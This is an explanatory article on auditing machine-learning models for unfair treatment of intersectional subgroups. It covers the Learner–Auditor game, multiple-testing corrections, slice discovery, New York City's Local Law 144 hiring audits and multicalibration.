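After a mistreated group is found, the classifier still has to be repaired, and a repair for one group can hurt another. Kearns and colleagues therefore set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of error and penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far. The Auditor then searches for the group with the highest unfairness score under the mixture of all the Learner's classifiers so far. If that score exceeds γ, a penalty for unfairness to that group is added and the next round begins.

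The Learner often favours a group in one round and harms it a few rounds later, so the final product is the whole mixture of classifiers. For each person, the system picks one classifier at random and uses its decision, so two people with identical records can get different answers. Kearns and colleagues proved that the game's equilibrium is the most accurate mixture that is γ-fair to every group in the family. A γ-fair classifier always exists, because accepting everyone treats all groups alike.

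One version of the algorithm provably gets close to equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds if each player can solve its own problem perfectly. The experiments used a simpler version, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. This version is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. The experiments also used linear regression instead of perfect solvers.

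The first test used records on 1,994 American communities, with 122 features from the census, a police survey and FBI crime figures. The Learner had to predict which communities were in the top 30 per cent for violent crime. The Auditor could define linear groups using 18 protected attributes, most of them about race, such as each race's share of the residents and of the police force. A group here is a set of communities, and a false positive is a community that the model wrongly labels as high-crime.

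Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models, from one with 12 per cent error and an unfairness score of 0.025 to one with 21 per cent error and no detected unfairness. Labelling every community low-crime would give 30 per cent error, so removing all the detected unfairness lost half of the first model's 18-point advantage over that trivial rule. Error rose much less when some unfairness was allowed to remain. In a larger study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same team cut the score from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 12 to 16 per cent. For a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, this is like reducing a gap in false positive rates from 26 points to less than 5.

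These results come from measurement, and the theorem guarantees little about them. With the experiment's cap on penalties, the theorem allows the final score to exceed γ by at least 0.1, about four times the unfairness of the unconstrained model. Kearns and colleagues measured error and unfairness on the records they had used for training, so the figures don't show how well the models would do on new communities.

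### Is it enough to equalise one attribute at a time?

In the larger study, Kearns and colleagues also examined whether fairness gerrymandering happens outside toy examples. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates across groups defined by single attributes, then searched for subgroups that those models treated unfairly. They compared the results with those of the Learner and Auditor game on four datasets.

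| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Did equalising single attributes also protect subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | Much less than the game did |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Almost as well as the game |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | Much less than the game did |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | Much less than the game did |

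On three of the four datasets, a model trained to pass single-attribute checks was still noticeably unfair to some subgroups. Law School was the exception. Its small number of protected attributes doesn't by itself explain why single-attribute checks were enough there, because Adult has even fewer and the checks were not enough. Reducing single-attribute gaps also reduced subgroup gaps on every dataset except Student, but by less than the game did. On Student, the game removed all detected unfairness and added 2 points of error, while single-attribute training added more than 3 points and still left an unfairness score of 0.002.

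The method's weak point is the Auditor, which relies on regression and so gives only a lower bound on unfairness. A model may look fair because the Auditor missed something. Kearns and colleagues tested this on the crime data by reducing the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and of Black residents, and checking 400 linear groups by brute force. At the start, 61 per cent of these groups had scores above 0.02. The model was more likely to mislabel communities with many white and few Black residents as high-crime, which most people probably wouldn't have guessed. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 1,301 no group scored above 0.0028. The regression therefore worked well with two attributes, but this test can't show that it works with 18. On the Adult data, the game still had not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

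### Exact search

Němeček and colleagues replaced the regression with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each attribute, the solver chooses whether to include it in the group's description and, if so, with which value. If the solver runs to completion, it proves that no other group in the family scores higher. The running time can grow exponentially, as the hardness result suggests, but modern solvers are fast enough for many real datasets.

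They compared this search with GerryFair, the software based on the work of Kearns and colleagues, on census records from California. Each search covered 50,000 people and looked for unfairness in the recorded outcomes, as if a perfect classifier had predicted them. Among conjunctions, the solver found the worst group and proved it was the worst. Among linear groups, it ran out of time before proving anything, but it consistently found groups with notably higher scores than GerryFair did. On some datasets, an audit with GerryFair could therefore miss unfairness in a model that a better search would find.

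The solver can also train fair classifiers. It trains a classifier, finds the group with the most unfair treatment, adds a constraint for that group and repeats the process. This avoids writing down all 56 million constraints. No run needed constraints for more than 47 groups to bring every group in the family within the limit. On people outside the training data, scores rose slightly above the limit, but mostly stayed below one and a half times its value.

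Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions because a linear group, defined by a weighted total of attributes, can combine parts of several subgroups. A regulator can act on "women over 60 on a low income" more easily than on everyone whose weighted total exceeds 3.7. To use conjunctions, however, someone must first decide where to divide each continuous attribute into bands.

### Auditing from outside with few queries

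All these methods assume that the auditor has thousands of decisions to study. An outside auditor may have to get each one by querying a company's system, which costs money and may be limited. Two teams have recently worked on reducing the number of queries.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measure how much better a model ranks cases for one group than for another. For a hate-speech detector, they compare each group's chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. After each batch of queries, their algorithm trains two stand-in models that match the detector's answers so far, one with the largest possible difference between the groups and one with the smallest. The true difference should lie between these two values. The algorithm then queries the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those answers will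 narrow the range fastest.

On a deliberately biased detector, this method took 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true difference, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, it took 340 queries instead of 1,748. The advantage shrinks when the auditor needs less precision. Getting within 0.05 on GPT-4.1-mini took 148 queries with this method and 212 with random sampling.

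Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, also want to protect the company's model from being copied. Their auditor submits one person from each group and learns only whether and how the decisions differ, for example that the man got the loan and the woman didn't. They also consider a company that falsifies some answers to hide its bias. To counter this, the auditor asks about many similar people and takes the most common answer. On records behind the COMPAS risk score, falsifying answers with a probability of 40 per cent raised the auditor's error only from 0.019 to 0.021. For an auditor who tried to reconstruct the whole model, the error rose from 0 to 0.074.

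Both methods compare groups chosen in advance rather than searching for unknown ones. Hartmann and colleagues start with a given pair of groups, and Ajarra and Basu start with groups defined by one protected attribute. Ajarra and Basu's method also shows where the gap between those groups is widest. In the COMPAS data, the racial gap varied with the number of earlier arrests, but someone still has to suspect race first. Both methods can measure a gap efficiently once a broader search or a complaint has identified the groups.

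### Groups that nobody recorded

An auditor can't check a combination of attributes if one of them is missing from the records. An early and influential example comes from medical imaging, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. A model can do well on the label as a whole and badly on one kind of tumour. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues called this *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), and found performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

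They looked for it in three ways. Doctors can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly. They can instead look for patterns in the model's errors. Or an algorithm can sort the images into clusters without subtype labels, and the auditor can compare error rates between clusters. Patient characteristics can matter as much as disease subtypes. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets, and that methods for improving a model's worst group usually assume the groups are already known.

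Clustering has since grown into a field called *slice discovery*. A slice is a set of cases that share some feature and on which a model makes unusually many errors. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), many methods search the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses internally to represent its inputs. Others have a program tag each image with descriptions, then search for combinations of tags with high error. This is the same as the search for conjunctions, except that a program supplies the attributes.

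Requiring the cases in a slice to have something in common prevents the auditor from declaring all the errors to be a slice, but the clusters depend on what the algorithm compares. *AIA²* (2026), which concerns models that mark names and other entities in text, explains that clustering by content groups similar texts whether or not the model fails on them, while clustering by the model's predictions puts unrelated texts together. Its method combines the two. The number of slices also strongly affects their quality, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb.

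*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a more basic objection to searching embeddings. During training, a neural network learns to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a clinic took the X-ray. A complex model can help reveal groups that nobody listed, but if variation it has learned to ignore still causes errors, its embeddings may contain too little trace of that variation for clustering to find.

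Slice discovery also requires people to count the errors, using the correct diagnoses, and to find out which patients are in the slice. The slice may contain images from one old scanner, which raises a question of fairness if that scanner serves a poorer hospital.

### Faces in bad light

An auditor can sometimes compute a missing attribute from the data. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) audited models that classify faces as male or female. They combined race and age with the conditions of the photograph, including brightness, sharpness and whether the person wore accessories such as glasses. Where a dataset had no labels for brightness and sharpness, they calculated both from the pixels.

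In the most extreme case, a widely used type of neural network was correct on 92.3 per cent of the faces in the UTKFace dataset. Its accuracy was 86.6 per cent on brightly lit photographs, the worst group for any single photographic condition, and 65.9 per cent for the worst combination of personal attributes and photographic conditions. An auditor who checked only one photographic condition at a time would have found a shortfall of about 6 percentage points and missed one of about 26.

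Two things weaken the comparison. Aslam and colleagues don't list accuracies for groups defined by race and age alone, so we can't tell how much of the 26 points a purely demographic audit would have found. They also excluded very small groups without stating the minimum size. The worst group's score of 65.91 per cent matches 29 correct answers out of 44, so that group may contain only a few dozen faces. The lowest score among many small groups will look bad partly by chance.

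They then retrained the models with several standard remedies and repeated the audit with the same group definitions. Giving more weight to rare groups raised the worst-group accuracy on UTKFace from 65.9 to 74.2 per cent without lowering overall accuracy. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest error, produced the smallest gap, 16.7 points. It narrowed the gap by 10 points, but about 3 of those came from a drop in overall accuracy. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the same method lowered the worst group's accuracy from 91.4 to 89.6 per cent. No remedy was best for every dataset and model.

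## How can a real gap in a small group be told from chance?

The lowest-scoring group in the audit of face classifiers may have contained only 44 faces. At that size, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 14 points, so chance would rarely produce a 26-point shortfall in a group chosen beforehand. But an auditor can't rely on that margin after searching many groups for the lowest score, as Aslam and colleagues did.

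### Ten people out of ten thousand

Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and looks at three attributes, each of which applies to 10 per cent of them. If the attributes are independent, about 1,000 applicants have the first, 100 have the first two and 10 have all three. If three of those 10 default, their default rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{10}}\approx 0.28.$$

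The true rate could plausibly be anything from 2 to 58 per cent, a margin of 28 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. If each attribute instead had four equally common values, each combination of the three would contain about 156 people, and the margin would be 7 points.

An auditor can calculate in advance how many people a group must contain for a test to have enough *power*, which is the chance of detecting a gap that really exists. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this for several fairness measures, including when groups differ in size. Suppose the bank refuses 20 per cent of applicants overall and 30 per cent of a subgroup. The auditor needs about 137 people in the subgroup for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the subgroup is defined by three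 independent attributes, each shared by 10 per cent of applicants, that means 137,000 applicants. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 530 people in the subgroup, or 530,000 applicants.

Comparisons of error rates use even fewer people, because a false positive rate is calculated only from those who should not have been flagged. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fair training when groups are small, includes a test on 4,522 income records divided into 228 overlapping subgroups. The average subgroup had 20 people, but the comparison used only the five with high incomes.

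### Testing hundreds of groups at once

A test at the 5 per cent level wrongly flags one group in 20 when no gap exists. An auditor who tests 738 groups should therefore expect about 37 false alarms if none of them has a real gap.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole audit, at or below 5 per cent. With 738 groups, each test has to meet a level of 0.007 per cent. The margin for a group of 156 people then grows from 7 points to about 15, and detecting the ten-point difference in refusals takes about 390 people instead of 137.

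A more lenient remedy limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts with each group's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true gap. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, to limit the rate to 10 per cent, compares the first with 0.1 × 1/738, the second with 0.1 × 2/738, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that group and every group before it. If there are 20 flags, the limit for the last one is 0.27 per cent, 40 times the Bonferroni level.

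The procedure depends on accurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applied it to four tests on 1,000 simulated people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. Two of the tests produced far more false flags than the procedure is supposed to allow.

Subgroups also overlap. Older women are also counted among women, so a lucky or unlucky sample of them affects both figures. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles this with the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much chance matters by resampling the records. The computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all. It measures how far each group's gap has moved, adjusts for group size, and keeps only the largest movement. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest movements gives a set of margins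 that should hold for every group at once.

This lets an auditor certify good performance as well as flag bad. In one example, a model gave ranges for 4,000 artificial data points that should have contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. Cherian and Candès checked 1,275 overlapping stretches of the data and could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2 per cent of the time in every stretch covering a fifth of the scale.

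They also audited the COMPAS risk score, using records on 6,781 defendants in 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited false flags to 10 per cent. They chose the more lenient kind of error control for flags because they consider wrongly flagging a group less serious than wrongly certifying that it is treated fairly.

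*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes these tests as valid in finite samples, but Cherian and Candès prove their guarantees only for large samples. Very small groups also get very wide margins. With the recommended settings, halving a group's size normally widens its margin by about 40 per cent. Below a chosen minimum share of the data (1 per cent in the example), halving the size makes the margin four times as wide.

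### Learning about a small group from larger ones

An auditor can get a better estimate for a small group by also using data from similar groups. *Partial pooling* combines the group's own rate with a prediction based on everyone else, and gives the group's own rate a weight of

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Here τ is the typical distance between a group's true rate and its prediction, n is the number of people in the group, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. Suppose a model that adds up the effects of age, sex and income predicts a refusal rate of 20 per cent, and true rates typically differ from such predictions by about five percentage points. If the bank refused 5 of the group's 10 members, the group's own rate has a weight of 0.14 and the pooled estimate is 24 per cent. If it refused 78 of 156, the weight is 0.71 and the estimate is 41 per cent.

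MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy), a standard method in social epidemiology, applies this idea to combined attributes. It fits an additive model, estimates how far each subgroup departs from the additive prediction, and shrinks that estimate towards zero when the subgroup is small.

Pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can hide unfair treatment of a single group. If the bank really does refuse half of all applicants in the group of 10, an estimate of 24 per cent is far too low. Pooling also does not guarantee few false alarms. Rahul and colleagues ran MAIHDA on 30 synthetic datasets with whole-number answers and no planted interactions, and MAIHDA flagged at least one false subgroup in 97 per cent of them. The method has no built-in control of errors across 738 subgroups, and rounding to whole numbers made the task harder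 for every method they tried.

### Penalising only what chance can't explain

Noise does more damage when engineers use an audit to retrain a model. If the training method penalises every observed gap, it lowers the model's accuracy to correct gaps that don't exist. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) proposes a measure called *significant excess* and a training method called SAFER to avoid this.

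The measure compares a group with everyone outside it and puts a 95 per cent interval around the gap. The significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearest end of that interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. If a group's approval rate is 15 points lower and the interval runs from 5 to 25, the excess is 5 points. If the interval runs from −3 to 33, the excess is zero. A model's score is the average excess over all groups. The intervals are not corrected for the number of groups, so some chance gaps still produce an excess above zero.

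During training, SAFER adds a penalty for the part of each group's gap that exceeds a similar threshold. The penalty fades rapidly below the threshold, so gaps that chance could explain have little effect on training. The method treats the threshold as fixed at each step, because otherwise the model could lower its penalty by making the estimates less certain. SAFER also applies a small extra penalty to every group, regardless of the evidence. Without it, progress on the COMPAS data stalled at an average excess of 6 points, compared with 1.8 points with it.

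The experiments compared SAFER with six other fairness methods on five datasets, using only settings that at least halved the average significant excess. SAFER had the lowest prediction error on all five. Its advantage over the best rival was clear on the Adult income data (0.383 against 0.411 in log loss, a standard measure of error) and tiny on German Credit (0.535 against 0.536). The comparison favours SAFER, though, because fairness was measured by the same quantity that SAFER is designed to reduce.

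The best evidence for ignoring gaps that could be due to chance comes from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 records. An ordinary model trained on half the records showed almost no provable gaps when tested on the other half. When the researchers removed SAFER's threshold and strongly penalised every gap, log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, roughly the same as giving everyone a 50 per cent chance.

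A further experiment used artificial data in which the true gaps were known. At one matched level of prediction error, SAFER left an average excess of 2.3 points in the groups with the strongest evidence, compared with 4.7 points without the threshold and 4.3 for a method that penalised every gap. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant over ten runs. SAFER also helped the smallest groups, cutting their excess by 10 points on the training data and 7 on new data. The method that penalised every gap cut it by 9 points on the training data but by less than 4 on new data. SAFER's threshold usually excluded these groups, so the benefit to them was indirect and an engineer can't count on it elsewhere.

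### Too strict or too loose

The same artificial data show that a statistical test reveals little about a small group. In some groups, the model was 15 percentage points less likely to approve people who deserved approval, while in others there was no true gap. The table shows how often an ordinary model's gap was statistically significant.

| Deserving people per group | True gap | Groups flagged |
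|---|---|---|
| 105 | None | 7% |
| 6 | 15 points | 11% |
| 34 | 15 points | 45% |
| 204 | 15 points | 98% |

With about six deserving people per group, the test missed nearly nine in ten of the mistreated groups. It flagged mistreated groups barely more often than groups with no gap, so a flag on a group this small is almost no evidence of mistreatment. A looser test would catch more of the mistreated groups but also flag more groups that the model treats fairly. A stricter test would detect almost no mistreatment in the smallest groups, which people with several uncommon attributes are the most likely to be in.

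The choice also affects how much data companies collect. Significant excess can only stay the same or fall as the intervals widen, so a company can improve its score by testing fewer people. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use hypothesis tests to design measures that encourage companies to gather more data. A regulator could encourage this by failing a model until the data rule out a gap larger than some tolerance. But then a small employer's model might fail simply because the employer has few applicants.

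*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating an unproven gap as unresolved and publishing it with its interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. For suspected harm in a very small group, it recommends looking at other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and what the organisation has done before. Such evidence would have suited the General Motors case, where the company's hiring history was enough to show, without estimating a rate, how seniority-based layoffs would harm Black women.

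### Interactions in answers about Indian personas

An auditor who wants to know whether two attributes interact faces a harder statistical problem, because an interaction combines the noise from several groups. On synthetic data, Rahul and colleagues' additive screen, which compares a combination with the sum of its parts, produced far fewer false alarms than the usual criterion, which compares it with each part alone. The two methods differ in what they measure and in what they assume chance looks like. Testing the changes separately shows what each one contributes:

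| What the test measures | What it assumes if there is no interaction | False subgroups per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a combination is farther from average than each part | Identity has no effect at all | 66.1 | 48% |
| The same | Attributes have effects that add | 0.03 | 32% |
| Distance from the sum of the parts | Attributes have effects that add | 0.09 | 84% |

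The false alarms came almost entirely from assuming that identity has no effect. Real answers do depend on identity, so nearly any combination looks surprising under that assumption. Changing the assumption removed the false alarms, but the usual measure still missed two-thirds of the planted interactions because many of them hardly changed a group's distance from the average.

To estimate how large a departure chance alone can produce, the additive screen first predicts each answer from the separate effects of all the attributes. It then makes 2,000 artificial datasets by keeping these predictions and randomly flipping the sign of what is left over, which cancels any interaction between attributes. It flags a subgroup only if its departure from the prediction is larger than the largest departure in 95 per cent of the artificial datasets. This controls the family-wise error rate, which is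 the chance of at least one false flag across all 738 subgroups.

The 84 per cent figure overstates how well the screen works, because the planted interactions copied ones that the screen had already found in real answers. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions in only one questionnaire item, the screen found 53 per cent of them. A separate regression on each item found 97 per cent, but about half of its flags were false.

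They then applied the screen to 13 openly available language models. The models answered 82 questions about each of 10,000 invented Indian people, described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, caste and religion. In an average model, the usual criterion flagged 52 subgroups (7.1 per cent) and the additive screen flagged 22 (3.0 per cent). Only about nine subgroups appeared on both lists, so about 13 of those flagged by the screen were ones the usual criterion had not flagged.

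A third of the screen's flags involved gender identity combined with sexual orientation. The effects were small. A typical model rated a queer transgender person 0.28 points less anxious, on a scale from 0 to 21, than expected from the separate effects of the two labels. This effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts, and only about half of all flagged subgroups were flagged again in a new sample of personas.

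Rounding can also create interactions between attributes. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2 and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On rounded answers with nothing planted, the additive screen flagged at least one false subgroup in 20 per cent of datasets, or 40 per cent if flags caused by rounding count as false. The researchers had promised in advance to use the stricter count, and they report both. Most of the published alternatives raised false flags in at least 73 per cent of datasets.

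With language models, an auditor can make up for small groups by writing more test cases. The main sample had too few personas for 47 combinations of caste and class, so Rahul and colleagues took personas and changed only those two labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. In 12 of the 13 models, this revealed an interaction that the main audit could not have found. This method shows how models respond to labels, but it does not measure how many people are harmed.

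These results also affect how to read earlier audits of hiring. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT for race and gender bias in hiring. According to Rahul and colleagues, it fitted an interaction term for one outcome at a time, so it did compare the combined effect of race and gender with the sum of their separate effects. Its weaker point is the number of tests. In the synthetic data, this kind of regression with ordinary standard errors produced a false flag in every dataset when applied to all the individual questions. A version that allows noise to differ between groups did so in only 3 per cent of datasets. A claim that race and gender interact in hiring therefore needs a correction that covers every outcome and combination tested, and a check that rounded ratings didn't create the effect. A gap between Black women and white men can be real without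 an interaction, and showing it doesn't require an additive baseline.

### Two biases that merely add

That last point is a serious objection to relying on the additive screen, which would not flag the older women in the additive loan example even though they were 20 points behind younger men. The screen also flags harmless or even favourable interactions, such as the slightly lower anxiety score. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns interaction and that an unflagged subgroup may still suffer harm.

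To find out who is badly treated, an auditor should compare each subgroup's outcomes with other people's, as Cherian and Candès do. The additive comparison then helps in choosing a repair. If the effects of sex and age only add, removing each gap separately also removes the gap for older women. If they interact, part of that gap will remain, and someone has to address the combination directly.

### New York City's hiring audits

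Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, auditors have to deal with small groups. Employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year and the results are public. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. They divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the employer must still publish the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for leaving the ratio out.

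The rule sets no minimum ratio, but many people compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the department's first worked example, with 2,571 applicants, only one combined group has a ratio below 0.8. Seven of 17 Native American women were selected, giving a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. This ratio could also be left out, because the group makes up under 1 per cent of applicants. Black men have a ratio of 0.81, just above the threshold, although the employer selected 42 per cent of 226 Black men and 52 per cent of 412 white men. Tested alone, that ten-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but it would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 13 comparisons with white men.

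The department's second example has only 168 applicants, so a group of four is 2.4 per cent of the data and its ratio must be published. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, tying them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75, even with no change in Hispanic men's scores.

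A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum percentage. In a pool of a million applicants, the 2 per cent exemption covers groups of almost 20,000, whose selection rates an auditor can measure to within a percentage point. In a pool of 168, it covers only groups of three or fewer. The rule lets employers use test data when they have too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but its definitions don't cover that term.

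Audits under the law often lack the necessary data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and showed that missing information about applicants' race and sex could often conceal violations of the four-fifths rule. They also cite an earlier count of 386 impact ratios, 20 per cent of which had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, though employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools.

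The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, where the department had found one. The department has since gained more staff, a data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) now advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

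## Do complex models serve unlisted groups better without being told to?

New York's rule specifies which groups auditors compare, and none is defined by age. An audit under the rule wouldn't show that an employer's model was badly wrong about older women, though it could be. A more accurate model might reduce this problem without anyone naming the group, because a model that predicts well for everyone also predicts well for older women. Whether training produces such a model depends largely on the size of the group.

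### Calibration for every group at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* that ordinary calibration is too weak to protect people within a group. If a lender gives everyone in a poor community the community's average score, the scores are calibrated for the community but underrate the members most likely to repay, just as ignoring essays underrated the strong writers.

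Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which demands approximate calibration on every group in a large collection 𝒞 at once. The groups can overlap. Write p_i for person i's true probability of default and x_i for the score. A model is multicalibrated to within a tolerance t if

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p_i-x_i \,\bigm|\, i\in S,\ x_i=v\,\bigr]\Bigr|\le t\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every score } v,$$

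leaving aside at most a share t of each group. If t is 0.02 and the collection includes older women, then older women who score 14 per cent must have an average risk between 12 and 16 per cent. The collection can contain every group that some type of computation can pick out, such as all combinations of four attributes, whether or not the law protects them.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such a model. It goes through the groups one by one, sorts each group's members by score, and compares each score with the actual default rate of the members who received it. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, it adjusts those members' scores by the difference. It stops once it can go through all the groups without making a correction.

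Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 14 per cent chance of default, and the bank wants its predictions calibrated to within two percentage points for women and for people over 60. Among applicants over 60, 4 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men default. The other 800 applicants are 400 women and 400 men, and 63 people in each group default.

1. The algorithm checks women. Their default rate is 13.4 per cent, which is close enough to 14.
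2. It checks people over 60. Their default rate is 7 per cent, so it lowers all 200 scores to 7.
3. It checks women again, who now have two different scores. The younger women's 14 per cent is still close enough, but the older women's 7 per cent is too high, so it lowers their scores to 4.
4. It returns to people over 60. Only the older men still score 7 per cent, and it raises their scores to 10.

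The older women now have the right score, although nobody listed them as a group. This doesn't always happen. In the gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, suppose only Black men and white women repay, and a model gives everyone a score of 50 per cent. That score is right on average for each race and each sex, so the algorithm changes nothing. The bank has to add combinations of attributes to the collection to protect Black women.

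The algorithm always stops, because every correction makes the model more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy here is *squared loss*, the average squared difference between scores and outcomes. Removing an average error of d from a share p of the population lowers this loss by pd², and the loss can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. Multicalibration therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues contrast this with equalising error rates, using the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Equal error rates could require a genetics company to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers, whereas multicalibration requires accurate risk estimates for all customers, even if more Ashkenazi customers then get false alarms.

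The number of records that guarantees success grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Covering the 56 million groups that Němeček and colleagues counted, instead of 728, takes less than three times as many records. But halving the tolerance multiplies the number by about 45, and making the smallest group a tenth of the size multiplies it by about 32. Computing time is a separate obstacle, because in the worst case finding a group to correct is as hard as auditing.

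### What a large network gets from training alone

The correction algorithm repairs a model that someone has already trained. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training could in principle do the same job. They use a different version of multicalibration, in which the tolerance applies to the whole population:

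$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\,\bigr]\Bigr|\le t .$$

The model's score for a person with features x is f(x), and y is 1 if the person defaults and 0 otherwise. The function c identifies the group, in the simplest case by equalling 1 for members and 0 for others. The left side is then the group's share of the population multiplied by its average error, so a group with share p can have an average error as large as t/p. With a tolerance t of 0.01, a group that is 2 per cent of the population can have an average error of 0.5 (50 percentage points).

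The theorem applies to a neural network with n nodes that has the lowest squared loss possible for its size. For all but at most (k + 2)/t² values of n, the network's predictions are multicalibrated to within t on every group that a smaller network with k nodes can recognise.

To see why, suppose the large network is off by more than t on one of these groups. An engineer could attach the small network that identifies the group's members and use its output to shift their scores. This takes k + 2 extra nodes, two of which keep the scores between 0 and 1, and it lowers the loss by more than t². So if the best network of size n is off by more than t on such a group, the best network with k + 2 more nodes has a loss more than t² lower. Squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so in any series of sizes spaced k + 2 apart, the loss can drop by that much at most 1/t² times. There are k + 2 such series,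 so at most (k + 2)/t² sizes can fail in this way.

With k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 unlucky sizes. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a size picked at random from a wide enough range is probably not one of them. An engineer can also avoid them altogether by adding a small penalty for each node during training.

The larger weakness is that the guarantee allows large errors in small groups. A tolerance of 0.1 limits the average error to 20 points in a group that is half the population and to 50 points in a group that is a fifth of it. For a 5 per cent group, the limit is 200 points, which has no effect because the error cannot exceed 100.

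The same proof gives a somewhat tighter bound when everyone is clearly either in the group or outside it. Shifting the members' scores by their exact average error d lowers the loss by pd², so pd² can't exceed t² at a lucky size. For the 5 per cent group, this limits the error to 45 points. Limiting it to 10 points requires t² = 0.0005, and up to 204,000 sizes could then be unlucky.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a training method that finds the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that a well-trained network is automatically fair. They note that the protection weakens as groups get smaller and doesn't cover groups the network can't recognise from its inputs, which may include racial groups.

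Still, the result identifies an advantage of high capacity. Adding a correction to a neural network produces a bigger neural network, so training can find the correction. The same is true of decision trees. It isn't true of a model that only adds the separate effects of each attribute, because a correction for older women depends on age and sex together. Błasiok and colleagues conclude that simpler models may have to trade accuracy against calibration, both overall and within groups.

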